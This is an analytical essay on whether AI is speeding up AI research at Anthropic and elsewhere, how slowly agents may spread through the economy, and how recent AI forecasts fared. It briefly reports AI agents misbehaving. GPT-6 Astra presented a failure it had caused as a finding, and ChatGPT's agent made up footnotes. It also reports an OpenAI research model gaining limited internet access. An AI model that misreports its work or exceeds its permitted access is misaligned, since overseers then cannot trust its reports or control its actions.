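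The benchmark scores alone are compatible with almost no acceleration or with nearly a tripling, so the case for a doubling depends on trusting METR's reading of evidence that outsiders can't see. Anthropic said publicly in August that AI was not yet doubling the speed of its research. According to Brinsa, the central estimate in the company's private report was just below 2, close to METR's own estimate, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the report's indicators. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said many of METR's conclusions matched his own. This agreement is some reassurance that METR didn't misread the data, but both estimates draw on the same internal evidence.

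Anthropic's safety policy also uses a factor of 2. It sets a threshold that is crossed when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the reason. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considered it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

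### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

The day after METR's assessment came out, Cotra (2026) argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a doubling of overall progress implies a much larger speed-up of the researchers. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and hadn't seen the unredacted version.

The first splits effective compute into training compute and algorithmic efficiency. Suppose that, over some period, training compute used to contribute one doubling and algorithms two. For progress to go twice as fast, the total has to rise from three doublings to six in the same period. Training compute still contributes one, so algorithms must contribute five, 2.5 times as many as before. If the two had contributed equally, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast. Cotra used a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about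 the acceleration and AI's share of it.

The second step goes from algorithms to labour. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and Cotra assumed that labour and experiments matter equally:

speed of algorithmic progress = √(labour × computing power for experiments)

If computing power for experiments stays on its old trend, labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up in algorithmic progress. Making algorithms improve 2 to 3 times as fast therefore takes 4 to 9 times as much labour.

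The third step accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes more and more labour. Suppose algorithms have improved at 2.5 times the old pace for four months. They are then six months ahead of the old trend, which is a little under one doubling if efficiency used to double every seven months. If research effort grows only with the square root of labour, and each doubling makes the next one take 41% more effort, then labour has to double each time. The labour needed therefore rises from about 6 times the original amount to about 11 times. Cotra's own estimate for today was about 10 times, with a wide range around it.

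She meant a tenfold speed-up of everything a researcher does, as if each researcher lived through ten days for every day that passed for everyone else. Ten times as many employees would achieve much less, because they would get in each other's way.

The result depends heavily on the square root in the second step, which assumes that extra labour can make up for scarce computing power to a moderate degree. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is 1 in Cotra's formula and lower when one input is a poorer replacement for the other. The next table varies only the elasticity, with labour and experiments equally important at the start.

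| Elasticity of substitution | Labour needed for algorithms to improve twice as fast | Three times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (good substitutes) | 3.3 times | 6 times |
| 1 (Cotra's assumption) | 4 times | 9 times |
| 0.7 | 5.4 times | 26 times |
| 0.5 (poor substitutes) | No amount is enough | No amount is enough |

The lower rows imply that AI has sped up Anthropic's researchers by even more than Cotra thought, but a 26-fold speed-up is hard to believe and an infinite one is impossible. If labour and computing power are poor substitutes, it is more likely that something besides labour caused part of the acceleration, or that the acceleration was smaller than METR estimated. Poor substitution would also limit future acceleration. With an elasticity of 0.7, even unlimited labour would make algorithms improve only about five times as fast unless computing power for experiments grew too.

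Smaller changes to the inputs roughly halve Cotra's figure. Greenblatt's model gives labour slightly more weight than computing power, with exponents of 0.55 and 0.45. If only the 1.7-fold pace is due to AI, and two-thirds of progress comes from algorithms, then algorithms have to improve about twice as fast. That takes 3.7 times the labour at the start and a little over 5 times after four months. A fivefold speed-up would still be extraordinary, but it is more plausible than a tenfold one.

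### What trials and surveys have found

METR first tried to measure the speed-up directly in early 2025, in a trial that randomly decided whether experienced open-source developers could use AI on each of their tasks. The developers took 19% longer with AI, although they believed it had made them about 20% faster. The models they used are long out of date, but the gap between their estimates and the measured result is still a reason to distrust self-reports.

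METR repeated the experiment with newer tools and, in February 2026, reported speed-ups of 1.04 to 1.2 times. It thought these figures were too low because, as AI improved, developers became less willing to work without it and increasingly withheld the tasks on which they expected it to help most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which gave developers less reason to accept a task they might have to do without AI.

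METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published on 30 November, avoids that problem by giving every participant AI. Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud randomly assigned participants to Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5 and gave them eight hours of active work to make the same fine-tuning script run faster. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus group achieved in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast.

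This figure comes on top of any speedup from Opus 4.6. If Opus made people 1.5 times as fast on this task, Fable would make them 2.7 times as fast as they are without AI. But the task is close to ideal for an agent, which can time each change to see at once whether it worked. Later hours of work on such a task also tend to bring smaller gains, so a slightly better result can look like a large saving in hours.

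Estimates from surveys are much higher, especially at Anthropic. In METR's survey of 349 technical workers, published in May, the median respondent thought AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. According to a post quoted by wunan, heavy users of Claude Opus 4.5 at Anthropic had reported a median speed-up of 2 times and a mean of over 3, though the post's author suspected that these numbers were inflated. The reported speed-up for Mythos Preview was about 4 times, and by October 2026, staff estimated about 12 times in informal emoji polls on Slack.

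Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked Anthropic to say whether its leaders believed such answers, and suggested that an outside party run the surveys. METR (2026) also criticized a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report because the sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, and the company had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR called the Slack polls very loose evidence.

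Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, checked such numbers against what people would give up for AI. He had at first largely endorsed METR's findings, explaining them by a sevenfold speed-up of labour. But by Greenblatt's formula, a company whose researchers work seven times as fast would rather lose 91% of its computing power for experiments, or fire 98% of its researchers, than lose AI. Tadepalli doubted that Anthropic's staff would agree with either claim. When OpenAI asked its own researchers what they would give up to use the latest AI instead of GPT-5.2, the median answer was 30% of their team's computing power, or 40% of its headcount. Those answers imply a speed-up of only about 1.3 times.

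Tadepalli's comparison is flawed because its baseline, GPT-5.2, was already a capable coding agent. The 1.3 measures only the gain since that model. If GPT-5.2 had doubled the researchers' speed, the total speedup would be 2.6. Still, asking people what they would trade is better than asking them for a multiple, because it makes them think about everything the team does, including the slow parts.

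### More code, but how much more research?

Thomas Kwa estimated the speed-up from Anthropic's code output rather than from people's opinions. In the second quarter of 2026, each contributor merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time, then under the economic model described earlier, this increase would make research about 2.8 times as fast, even if AI helps with nothing else.

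In July, Kwa showed that this result barely depends on how well code substitutes for other work. If code is a poor substitute (an elasticity of 0.5), researchers whose coding speeds up shift towards other work and spend only 17% of their time on coding. To produce eight times as much code in that time, they must code 23 times as fast, and their overall speed-up is 2.7 times. If code is a good substitute (an elasticity of 2), they shift towards coding and spend 83% of their time on it. They then need to code only 4.8 times as fast, and their overall speed-up is 2.9 times.

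The weak point of this estimate is that the new code may be worth less than the old. In METR's first trial, developers allowed to use AI wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines for the same kind of task. Dividing Anthropic's code output by the middle of that range, 1.8, lowers the estimated speed-up to 2.1. People also use AI to write code they wouldn't have bothered to write by hand, such as extra charts and small tools. One of Kwa's colleagues thought the real increase in code might be closer to 2.5-fold than eightfold, which would make researchers only about 1.6 times as fast, compared with Kwa's central estimate of 2.5 times.

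The next table uses Greenblatt's formula to convert these figures into overall progress. It assumes that algorithms account for two-thirds of progress and ignores ideas getting harder to find.

| Evidence | Speed-up of labour | Implied pace of overall progress |
|---|---|---|
| METR's February trial results | 1.04 to 1.2 | 1.01 to 1.07 |
| OpenAI researchers' trade-offs, compared with GPT-5.2 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
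| METR's survey of technical workers | 1.4 to 2 | 1.1 to 1.3 |
| Kwa's estimate from Anthropic's code | 2.5 | 1.4 |
| Anthropic's Slack polls | 12 | 2.9 |

The pace of 1.7 that METR attributes to AI lies between the last two rows. Kwa's figure covers April to June, before Anthropic's staff had the models they were using in October, so a somewhat higher figure by autumn would not be surprising. The low figures at the top come from other people using older models or from comparisons with another AI model. They are consistent with METR's figure, but suggest that few people outside the leading companies were working several times as fast.

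Anthropic also estimates, based on ratings by its own models, that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. According to Mowshowitz, Todd extended the trend and projected that Claude would lead most of the research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year.

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan objected that handing over a task, automating it and making progress faster are different things. Many software teams now have AI write nearly all their code, yet they release products only moderately faster, and it's unclear how much their users have gained. He expects people to keep doing the work between tasks, which is hard to specify but still necessary. In Anthropic's chart, the highest level of automation was still 0%. The 26% figure is therefore good evidence that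 people at Anthropic delegate much more than they did in February, but weak evidence about the speed of research, which METR did try to measure in its assessment.

### What could slow the feedback

Computing power for experiments is the most immediate limit. Most of the AI researchers interviewed for *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* said the time it takes to run experiments was the main constraint on a speed-up from abundant AI labour. One said a backlog of experiments was already waiting to run. An agent can set up ten experiments in an afternoon, but each may wait days for chips.

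Tadepalli used the same point to question METR's 80%. He noted that METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute but not in compute for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips. If Anthropic had doubled its experiment compute relative to trend, overall progress would be about 1.24 times as fast without any help from AI. The labour speed-up needed to explain a doubling in the pace of progress would then fall from about 5.3 to 3.

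A 24% gain is roughly the share that METR left for causes other than AI, so the two accounts can both be right. Tadepalli went further and expected experiments to matter about as much as AI labour. For that to be true, Anthropic would need nearly three times its trend level of computing power for experiments, which would be hard to obtain within a year while it also trains larger models and serves more customers. Outsiders can't tell whether METR's redacted evidence settles the point.

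There is also a good argument that computing power limits research less than researchers think. A few years ago, leading companies had perhaps a hundredth of the computing power they have today. If labour and computing power were very poor substitutes, that growth would have left companies with spare chips and a severe shortage of people, and extra labour would now help enormously. Researchers instead complain about a lack of chips, which fits Cotra's moderate case better.

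Ideas also become harder to find, but this effect builds more slowly. Suppose each doubling in algorithmic efficiency takes 41% more research effort than the last. If effort grows with the square root of labour, as Cotra assumes, labour must double each time to keep the same pace. Each doubling also lets a company run roughly twice as many copies of its AI on the same chips, so on these numbers the extra copies alone would keep the pace roughly steady. Progress would speed up if each generation of AI were also better at research, and slow down if the extra copies mostly duplicated each other's work.

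Research judgement may be the hardest of the three limits to measure. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved before. But on a more open-ended research task, it chose poorly which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise. METR thought Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier projects lasting several weeks. In September, METR (2026) found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was substantially better than Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results, based largely on a constrained contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. METR still thought full automation of AI research was unlikely.

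The part of a researcher's work that AI doesn't help with limits their overall speed-up. Someone who used to spend a tenth of their time choosing experiments and interpreting surprising results can't become more than ten times as fast until AI helps with those too. For the twelvefold speed-up in the Slack polls to be right, the work AI doesn't help with must have taken up at most 8% of the old working week. That's hard to reconcile with the poor research choices METR saw models make in June and the useless evaluation designs it collected from public models in November. The figure is more plausible as a speed-up on the particular tasks respondents had in mind.

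Google DeepMind's recovery is also evidence against a decisive feedback loop. Tadepalli had counted the company out because he believed its internal models were weaker, but by November its newest Gemini models were competitive again. If better internal models make research several times faster, a company that starts behind should fall further behind. But Google could have caught up by spending more or copying public ideas, and its unreleased models may still be weaker, so the recovery is only modest evidence against METR's estimate.

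### Superintelligence within a year?

Cotra wrote that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. The conclusion depends on how much each improvement raises the pace. In the following example, superintelligence is eight years away at the old pace, and progress is now twice as fast.

| Each further year's worth of old progress changes the pace by | Time to superintelligence |
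|---|---|
| +100% | 12 months |
| +41% | 19 months |
| +20% | 28 months |
| 0% | 4 years |
| −10% | 6 years |

In the first row, the first year's worth of progress takes six months, the next takes three, and the rest follow quickly. METR's central estimate is that Anthropic made about two years' worth of progress in one year, while the pace roughly doubled. Taken literally, that is closest to the second row. But METR attributes only part of the acceleration to AI, and we can't tell from one year of data how the next improvement will affect the pace.

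*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This supports the upper rows, particularly because METR had seen details of possible bottlenecks that it couldn't publish. METR's estimate is also well above the speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 times that Greenblatt had expected for 2026, which gives the upper rows some further support.

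The eight years in the example are a guess, though, and the last of them may not resemble the first. METR measured progress on well-specified tasks. Tadepalli argues that its findings are not evidence about the step from a Superhuman AI Researcher to AI that matches top experts in every field, which may require data from outside AI companies that faster research can't produce. Anthropic's faster progress on benchmarks gives someone who already expected this step to be slow little reason to change their mind.

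Superintelligence by late 2027 therefore requires METR's central estimate to be about right, the acceleration to compound strongly, and abilities outside AI research to follow almost immediately. Each is possible, and the first is more likely than not, but there is little direct evidence for the other two. In late November, Kokotajlo discussed the question with the AI researcher Ege Erdil in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). Kokotajlo expected superintelligence in 2027 and gave a probability of more than 50% to an intelligence explosion before 2029 that would produce AI more competent than any human expert. Erdil, whose median for full automation is 2040, gave such an explosion about 20%.

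## Why might capable agents still take years to transform the economy?

An AI company can use a new model in its own research the day the model finishes training. A hospital or an insurer usually takes much longer, so AI may be able to do a kind of work well before output, jobs or science visibly change. Suppose a forecaster expected AI to be capable of most office work by 2040 and to change national output by 2050. If agents make AI capable of that work by 2030 and adoption still takes ten years, the forecast for output moves to 2040. But if the change in output also depends on robots or laws that won't be ready until 2045, the forecast moves only to 2045.

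### Epoch AI tries to automate itself

By early 2026, GPT-5.2 had matched industry experts on GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of realistic work tasks, yet the economic effects of AI remained small. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) attributed this gap partly to benchmarks, which favour tidy tasks that a computer can grade quickly. The researcher Anson Ho therefore gave the agents available in February three tasks from his own job, and they failed all three. Claude Code rebuilt an interactive economic model as a working website, but many of its predictions differed greatly from the original's. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an article that, after about forty comments, still had so many small errors that Ho would rather have started again. ChatGPT's browser agent copied another article into a newsletter and made up the footnotes.

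Epoch AI then turned this into a regular test. In the October round, six models attempted 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, data-centre research and research design (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model had its own workspace and Google account, about as much background as a new employee would get, and one attempt at each task with no human help.

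Epoch AI scored AI models' work against the requirements it sets for its staff, with 100% meaning that it could safely hand the task over. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for the highest average score, 65%. Hong, Burnham and Bye would have rejected or sent back the work on every task if a person had submitted it.

The failures had much in common. The best models did fairly well at coding and data analysis, but worse at judging what mattered or whether a result made sense. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of the runs returned nothing, then reported this as an important finding about the models it was testing. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's graphic style but still made a chart too crowded to read easily. Someone who knew the job would probably have noticed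 either mistake when reviewing the work.

Models that score 65% may be less than 65% of the way to automating these tasks, because they may have met the easier requirements and one missed requirement can spoil the whole piece of work. If a report has to meet 20 requirements and a model meets each with a probability of 65%, independently of the others, it produces an acceptable report about once in 5,500 attempts. At 95% per requirement it succeeds 36% of the time, and at 99%, 82%. Real failures tend to cluster, so the actual numbers would differ, but most of the work could still become safe to hand over during the last few percentage points of improvement.

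Epoch AI, a small organisation that studies AI, began using AI for one task almost as soon as a model could do it. It removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right first time, and it now partly automates that step in its daily work.

In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models met Epoch AI's standard for an employee. The six included the two newer models in the title, which lead Epoch's Capabilities Index. Fable 5.2 scored a record 174 on the index, eight points above Fable 5.1's score in October (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). That gain is about half a year of progress at the usual pace, but it wasn't enough for Fable 5.2 to meet the employee standard.

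The same week, the business-school professor Ethan Mollick called Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI. Mollick (2026) defined AGI in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* as AI that is as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. This definition leaves out physical work, dealing with people and, as he noted, most actual jobs. He also found that the model was still well behind people in important parts of many tasks. His view is compatible with Hong's, because an employer needs those parts done too.

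Epoch AI's test covers one unusual workplace, and Epoch's own staff set the standard. A broader test uses projects from paying clients in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis, and human evaluators judge whether the AI's work is at least as good as a professional's. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent passed 2.5% of projects when the benchmark came out. Claude Opus 4.8 later reached 8.3% and Fable 5 reached 15.8%, with help from better scaffolds. Agents still fail most of these projects, but the sixfold rise suggests that progress is not confined to benchmarks a computer can grade.

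### What the economic record shows

AI companies' revenue has grown faster than most forecasters expected. According to Todd, OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue (a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve) had reached about $100 billion by July 2026, whereas superforecasters had predicted $90 billion for the end of the year. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calculated that the leading companies' revenue, excluding Google's, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026.

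Yet $100 billion is less than 0.1% of world output, which is over $110 trillion a year. The next table shows how long revenue would take to reach $5 trillion, a little over 4% of today's world output.

| Yearly growth from July 2026 | Revenue reaches $5 trillion |
|---|---|
| Eightfold | Mid-2028 |
| Fourfold | Spring 2029 |
| Twofold | Early 2032 |

Revenue can understate how useful AI is, because customers may pay much less than the work is worth to them. Todd estimates that an agent can do a coding task for about 30 cents that would cost $30 from a person, and the customer keeps the difference. Revenue could also overstate AI's usefulness if companies are paying for trials that produce nothing useful. Todd likes revenue as a measure because it's hard to manipulate, but it measures what customers will pay. A large change in national output would require far more of them to reorganise their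 work.

People still use AI for only a small share of their work. At the end of 2025, they used it for 5.7% of work tasks, compared with the 4% most forecasters had expected. If those tasks took as long as others and AI halved that time, total working time would fall by a little under 3%. Spread over the three years since ChatGPT's release, that's about 1% a year, which ordinary ups and downs in the economy could easily hide.

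Use has risen since. Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* in October that near-daily use of AI had more than doubled. In a survey by Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos, one in five workers said AI now did all or nearly all of at least one task that they or their team used to give to a coworker or contractor. The task they named most often was data analysis, at 7.1% of respondents. Reading documents for work came next at 5.7%, and record-keeping was third at 5.3%.

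These answers are evidence of substitution for tasks rather than whole jobs. A contractor who loses a few hours' work a month still counts as employed, and a coworker may do other work instead. As of late October 2026, Todd saw no large effect on GDP or employment.

That absence is weaker evidence for forecasters than it seems, because Todd and most other forecasters had expected it. So had Kokotajlo in 2021, although his median forecast at the time was about 2029. Only someone who had predicted a visible boom by now should move their forecast to a later date because of it. Agents that pass tests like Epoch AI's for several years without affecting output would be much stronger evidence that adoption is slow.

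### Why automating 90% of a job isn't enough

Consider an accountant who spends ten hours on each client. Nine go on preparing the accounts, and one goes on meeting the client, settling doubtful points and signing. If an agent prepares the accounts instantly, each client still takes an hour, so the accountant can serve ten times as many and no more. In general, if AI speeds up a share a of the work by a factor of s,

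overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − a) + a ÷ s)

| Share of the job automated | AI is 10 times as fast | AI is 100 times as fast | AI is instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| 90% | 5.3 times | 9.2 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 50 times | 100 times |

Even a tenfold gain depends on the accountant trusting the agent. If checking its work takes an hour per client, the gain falls to fivefold. There also have to be ten times as many clients who want an accountant. Otherwise, the firm will do the same work with fewer people, which lowers costs but raises output only when those people find other useful work.

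The same arithmetic applies to a whole economy. If half of all work were physical and couldn't be automated, instant AI for the other half would at most double output, and only after everyone had moved into physical work. People can exceed these limits by changing what they do. Todd says researchers could switch to projects that need large amounts of basic engineering, and the accountant's clients might decide they don't need the meeting.

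People often can't tell in advance which part of a job will delay the rest. Ho pointed out that even if Claude wrote better questions for Epoch AI's podcast interviews than its staff do, the host would still have to understand the answers and ask good follow-up questions. In February, he gave even odds that AI would be able to do the last of his three tasks by late 2028 or early 2029, but he expected to keep his job for a handful of years after that, doing whatever AI still did badly.

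The bottom row of the table, however, suggests that the final stage could be fast. Going from 90% to 99% of a job automated raises the limit from ten times to a hundred, the same tenfold increase as automating the first 90%. A forecaster who accepts the bottleneck argument should therefore expect modest effects for a long time, then rapid change if the last human tasks are automated. That rapid change had not begun in any major sector by April 2026, when Cotra noted that removing all the people would still reduce output by 100%.

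### The case for slow diffusion

Narayanan and Kapoor have made the best-known case that AI will take decades to transform the economy. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish three stages: researchers develop new AI methods, companies build products with them, and those products slowly spread through society. They argue that faster progress in methods does little to speed up the later stages, which depend on how quickly people and institutions change.

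Their historical example is electricity. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with one big electric motor gained little. The large gains came decades later, after owners gave each machine its own motor, rearranged the factory floor around the flow of work and changed how they trained and organised staff. If AI is similar, an insurer that adds an agent to its existing claims process will see only a small benefit until it redesigns the process.

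They expect adoption to be even slower where mistakes are dangerous. US hospitals used a commercial tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and researchers later found that it missed two-thirds of cases while raising many false alarms. Experiences like this make hospitals and regulators want evidence from real use, which takes time to collect and is still needed even when models become more capable. Similarly, developers of self-driving cars can expand only as fast as they can show that the cars are safe.

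Agents weaken part of this argument. Programmers often had to connect earlier business software to a company's other systems, but an agent can use the same screens as employees. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra can fill in online forms, update customer records, and install and test other software. In simulations on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, it scored 72.6% at about 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes. Continual learning would make it easier for an agent to also learn a firm's practices, and such an agent could take over a clerk's tasks without anyone reorganizing the office.

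Falling prices also speed adoption. Epoch AI found that the price of a given level of performance was falling faster for AI than it had for any other transformative technology. A company can try an agent on its invoices for a few dollars, without the kind of investment that a new factory floor required. If it hesitates, a new competitor can build its business around agents from the start.

This reply is convincing about the cost of installing AI and teaching it a job, but weak on trust and responsibility. While ChatGPT's agent was garbling Ho's footnotes, its cursor hovered over the button that would have sent the article to more than ten thousand subscribers. Ho was watching closely, and employers will keep paying someone to watch as long as such accidents are likely. An agent that scores 72.6% on computer use still makes many mistakes. Agents probably shorten adoption by years in offices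 where errors do little harm and are easy to reverse, and by much less in medicine or aviation.

The slow-diffusion argument is weak inside AI companies, which can use their own models without anyone else's permission. If agents there produced a Superhuman AI Researcher and then much more capable systems, those systems might solve some of the problems that slow adoption elsewhere, for instance by designing better robots or finding their own mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that progress inside a laboratory can go that far without feedback from real use. The disagreement about diffusion is therefore partly the older disagreement about whether automated AI research can supply what current models lack.

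### Robots, power and pauses

Physical work is the largest obstacle that better software can't remove by itself. Even an excellent robot design needs factories, suppliers and safety tests before there are millions of robots. People may also keep doing some office work for a while because using AI for it costs too much. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) think many tasks are already too unimportant to justify paying for Fable 5.2, and they expect AI's impact to become even more uneven. Their benchmark deliberately excludes government and real estate and focuses on fields such as chip design, biology and finance.

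Computing power also limits how many agents can work at once. In the spring of 2026, Todd estimated that the world's computing power, running AI with GPT-5's abilities, could produce about as much as 100 million human workers, roughly 3% of the world's workforce. Epoch AI's October estimate for the near future went as high as nearly two billion agents, but only if they ran on cheap models. If AI became a full substitute for office workers while chips were still scarce, Todd thought the price of computing could rise towards white-collar wages, about $50 an hour. Companies with less valuable work would then have to wait.

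Bogaart and colleagues report that the AI computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that rate continued for four more years, the capacity added in 2030 would be nearly 40 times that added in 2026. However, the International Energy Agency projected in November 2026 that data centres' electricity use would only double by 2030, to 1,000 terawatt-hours, because of slow grid connections and shortages of power equipment. More efficient chips will make up some of the difference, but growth in computing capacity will probably have to slow.

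Governments and companies may also slow AI down on purpose. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing automated AI development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposes a general pause, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he proposed that a company should wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next. If an Automated Coder were four such models away, these waits would delay it by eight to twelve months.

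OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it voluntarily paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. An eleven-day pause hardly matters to a forecast, but a serious accident could lead to one lasting months or years. Such a pause would directly delay new capabilities, but it would affect output much less in the meantime if most firms were still learning to use existing models.

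## How did recent forecasts fare, and how have forecasters moved?

Most people who have made numerical forecasts of AI progress since 2022 underestimated its speed. The leaders of AI companies are the main exception, because several of their predictions were too early. Nobody can judge the accuracy of forecasts of transformative AI yet, so the record covers test scores, revenue and other things that people can check within a year or two.

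### Test scores, task lengths and revenue

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict the future, held a large tournament for subject specialists and superforecasters. Superforecasters have an excellent record on geopolitical questions. Most earned the title by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in one year of a US government tournament, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025).

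Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probabilities each group had given to the scores that language models later reached. The superforecasters, who had the best record in geopolitics, were more surprised by the results than the specialists. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the specialists had given the eventual score a 21% chance and the superforecasters 9%. The figures were 25% and 7% on MMLU, which has exam questions from many subjects, and 44% and 20% on QuALITY, a reading test with long passages.

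The institute has surveyed a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public since June 2025. Todd, who belongs to the panel, compared some of its forecasts with the results in October 2026.

| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
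| LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's annualised revenue | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd was more optimistic than most of the panel about the first two tests and was still far too slow.

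The panel seems to have underestimated how quickly time horizons would grow. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May. When the survey opened, METR's highest published 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours. The median forecasts for the end of the year were 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May, METR published a horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview.

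Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of December would have required a doubling about every seven months, METR's original trend. At the faster pace METR had reported in January, one doubling every 131 days, it would have reached about 5.8 hours. Todd had forecast 6 hours, and in October he thought that was on track. He blamed his earlier errors partly on not knowing, in early 2025, whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so he often picked a number halfway between the two trends.

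His other mistake was to think of progress in percentage points. If a model's score on a test doubles from 2% to 4%, three more doublings take it to 32%, but adding two points each time gives only 10%. Scores have to level off as they approach 100%, so the mistake matters most for tests that models have barely begun to solve.

A group with much shorter timelines predicted AI test scores more accurately. At the start of 2025, 421 people, many of them junior AI professionals, answered an AI Digest survey. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scored their answers.

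| Quantity at the end of 2025 | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning research problems | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, real software problems | 55% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
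| Americans who named computers or technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

This group's FrontierMath forecast was off by less than a point, while the institute's panel expected progress on the benchmark more than a year too late. But the group underestimated revenue by almost half. Many respondents seem to have assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, but it grew about 4.8-fold. The survey had also given them a figure from August 2024 that was already out of date.

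Accuracy on these questions is weak evidence of who will be right in the long run. Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 also tended to predict higher test scores, but their forecasts were no more accurate than everyone else's. Those who expected them later did slightly better, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

### Twenty-eight years early

The largest error was in mathematics. The AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 expected AI to solve its first problem of Millennium Prize rank in about 2054. By Todd's account, AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem about the motion of fluids, in September 2026, and had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October. A second Millennium Prize problem, the Riemann hypothesis about prime numbers, followed in November. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*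 (Understanding AI, 2026) reported that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had found a proof with Claude. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

Other forecasters did better than the researchers but were still far off. In August and September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel whether AI would solve such a problem or substantially help to solve one (*Wave 2*, 2025). The experts put the chance at 60% by 2040. Todd gave it 7% by the end of 2027. He had expected a wide gap between hard problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and problems that need a new idea. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few people who predicted the result. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called his July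 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

Proofs are easy to check, which suits agents, so the error is weak evidence that the same researchers are equally wrong about management or nursing. It's better evidence against relying on distant survey dates in general. When people think a problem is very hard and have no trend to extend, they may give a date thirty years away just to say that they don't expect a solution soon.

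### How *AI 2027* compares with events

The AI Futures Project has graded its scenario, *AI 2027*, by comparing how fast events moved in the scenario and in reality. For example, OpenAI was valued at $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025. In the scenario, leading companies reached $500 billion in June, about two months later. OpenAI reached that valuation in October, after about six months, so on this measure events moved at roughly a third of the scenario's pace.

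In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in February that overall progress was at about 65% of the pace the AI 2027 scenario predicted. By August, Lifland and colleagues had raised this to between 70 and 90%, depending on which measures they included and how they combined them. That is fast, given that Astral Codex Ten had described the scenario as about the 80th percentile for speed.

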